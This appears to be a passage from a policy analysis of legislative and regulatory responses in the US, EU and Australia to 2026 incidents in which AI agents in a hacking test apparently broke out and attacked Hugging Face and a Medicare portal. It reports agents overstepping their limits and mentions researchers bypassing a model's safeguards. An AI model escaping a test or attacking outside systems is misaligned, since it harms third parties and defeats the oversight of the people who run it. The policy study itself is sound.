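The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, including a duty to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the breaches at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned that reading because the breaches happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute as the first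 real test of the law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. Its narrow definition of these incidents covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, except in a test designed to bring out the deception. A break-in that injured nobody and began in a hacking test probably falls outside this definition. The state could still ask whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, which must cover risks from using models inside the company. It could fine the company at most $1 million per violation.

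New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but its main duties were not due to begin until January 2027, so it did not apply to the 2026 incidents.

The most forceful American action of the year came in June, before any of the incidents were public. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. Roll Call reports that the controls covered only foreigners, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. The department lifted the controls later that month. A government can evidently act on a demonstration by researchers within days or weeks, even when nobody has been harmed, if one department already has the power to act alone. It is less clear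 that the department used this power well, since a rule aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

### Proposed, enacted and enforced

The table lists the main responses in order. Axios is the source for the September agreement between the United States and China, and the Washington Examiner for the American task force.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Response | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
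| 23 July | Representatives Lieu and Moran | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed, in committee |
| September | United States and China | Talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Announced |
| 24 September | Arizona's attorney general | Appeal to Congress for AI legislation | No legal effect |
| 29 September | White House and AI companies | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Signed, voluntary |
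| 29 September | Australian government | Urgent security review of outdated government computers | Ordered |
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee | Hearing on rogue AI agents | No legal effect |
| 1 October | Senators Hawley and Murphy | AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed |
| 4 October | President Trump | Task force called the Super Intelligence Force | Announced |
| October | European Commission | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Existing law in use, replies under assessment |
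| 10 November | Australian government | AI safety regulator, mandatory protections and penalties | Planned, legislation due in 2027 |

None of these bills appears to have passed. The nearest thing to enforcement is in Europe, where the Commission has begun to use powers it already had. Its AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened any proceedings.

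State legislatures could also act, but Congress might stop them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that are stricter than the federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that no bill text had followed.

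### A kill switch that leaves out the breach behind it

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency. A developer without that ability could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million.

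The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, but an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". ("Red-teaming" means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI was not yet selling, and both facts seem to put it outside the bill, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

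On the most natural reading, the law would not have required OpenAI to report the event that prompted it, although a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, and the government would write more detailed rules later. The law may not cover the Medicare breach either, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual public safeguards. A bill of this kind is hard to write in two days, so Lieu and Moran had probably drafted much of it beforehand, as Kingdon would have expected, with released products in mind. The FRONTIER Act also grew out of a draft that its sponsors published in June.

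Two proposals at the Senate hearing on 30 September fit the incidents better because they would let outsiders see inside the companies, where the failures happened. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access while companies are still developing a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, asked for companies to disclose their incident logs to outsiders. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo put the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face at about 1,000 and expected future groups to be hundreds of times larger.

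Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, preferred liability. He argued that an AI agent is a product, and that whoever makes it recklessly should pay for the damage. His bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. LaCasse describes the bill as planned, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as already introduced. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for humans. For deaths and serious injuries, he recommended strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove intent or carelessness.

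Unlike the Kill Switch Act, liability would cover failures that begin in testing. It would also apply to dangers nobody has listed in advance. But it works only if somebody survives to sue and the company can pay damages, so it is a remedy only for recoverable errors.

### Australia's plans

The Australian government says its new regulator will be able to penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm because the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

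These commitments are looser than they sound. The relevant recommendation is only that officials "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026), and it sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Ministers have promised to go further, but the law will come in 2027 at the earliest. The government was already preparing national AI standards, so the breach pushed an existing plan forward. It immediately ordered departments to check their old computers (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026), which is useful but addresses the target's weakness rather than the agent's behaviour.

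Two ministers gave different accounts of the same near miss on the same day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but there "might be more serious implications" elsewhere. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review showed how good the country's cyber defences were, and that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence". In Dillon's terms, Albanese described a vulnerable near miss and Marles a resilient one. If the psychological research applies to voters, Albanese's account is more likely to sustain support for the law until 2027. The government has not published the full review, so nobody outside it can check either account.

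The e-mail that sat in a public inbox suggests another problem, which new penalties alone would not solve. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI policy has concentrated on preventing failures and neglected how companies and governments would respond together when one occurs. The paper, which predates the incidents, proposes a public registry where companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file in advance what they would do if a given event occurred. International health rules already require countries to report certain outbreaks by a deadline and through a fixed channel. With a similar arrangement for AI, OpenAI would have known whom to contact and how soon, though this would not have helped in the weeks before it found the breach.

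### The case against new rules

American opponents of regulation mostly cite competition with China. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican, acknowledged people's fears about AI but said the country had to keep innovating and should not fall behind China. Rick Scott said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". They reason much like the players in Tan's race model.

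The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September leading AI executives signed a commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and lists layers of controls and audits it should have. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that President Trump called the document "morally binding". Defenders could say that companies understand their own systems best and can change their tests immediately, whereas Congress may take years. OpenAI did say within days that it was strengthening the protections around its tests. But a promise without a penalty is weakest when keeping it would let a rival get ahead, and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

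Others distrust the government more than the companies. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, objects that the Kill Switch Act would let officials shut down AI technology on a whim. The Commerce Department's action in June gives this objection some force, since a narrow order had much wider effects than intended. Hawley, by contrast, suspects that AI companies want to write the rules themselves, so he opposes the antitrust exemption they have sought as part of a national AI law.

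Public concern was high before the incidents. A Gallup survey in the spring of 2025 found that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a Pew survey that June, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. These polls cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. They suggest that a lack of public support was not why Congress failed to agree on a national law, although people who favour a rule in a survey may not care enough about it to change their vote.

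### Chatbots and children

Laws to protect children from chatbots are a useful comparison because the harm they address had identifiable victims. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Less than a month later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one such law, SB 243.

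The law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also regularly remind the user that it is not a person. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law took effect in January 2026, less than two years after Setzer's death. States have also gone to court over children's safety. Marcus mentions Florida's suit against OpenAI in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*.

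A bill did not need named victims to become law, since Newsom had signed SB 53, which had none behind it, two weeks before SB 243. But SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, while SB 243 changes what a product must do and lets injured people sue. Despite a child's death and a parent's grief, Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many chatbots away from minors altogether.

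The two subjects differ in other ways that may matter as much. A rule about children's chatbots costs companies relatively little, and nobody argues that reminding American teenagers to take a break would make the United States lose to China. Such a rule is also easier to understand than one about tests inside a laboratory. Still, the two Senate hearings were strikingly different, though Hawley chaired both. Parents testified in 2025 about children who had died, while the witnesses in 2026 were researchers, a law professor and a security executive. The harms Hawley described at the later hearing, a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank that had shut down, were hypothetical.
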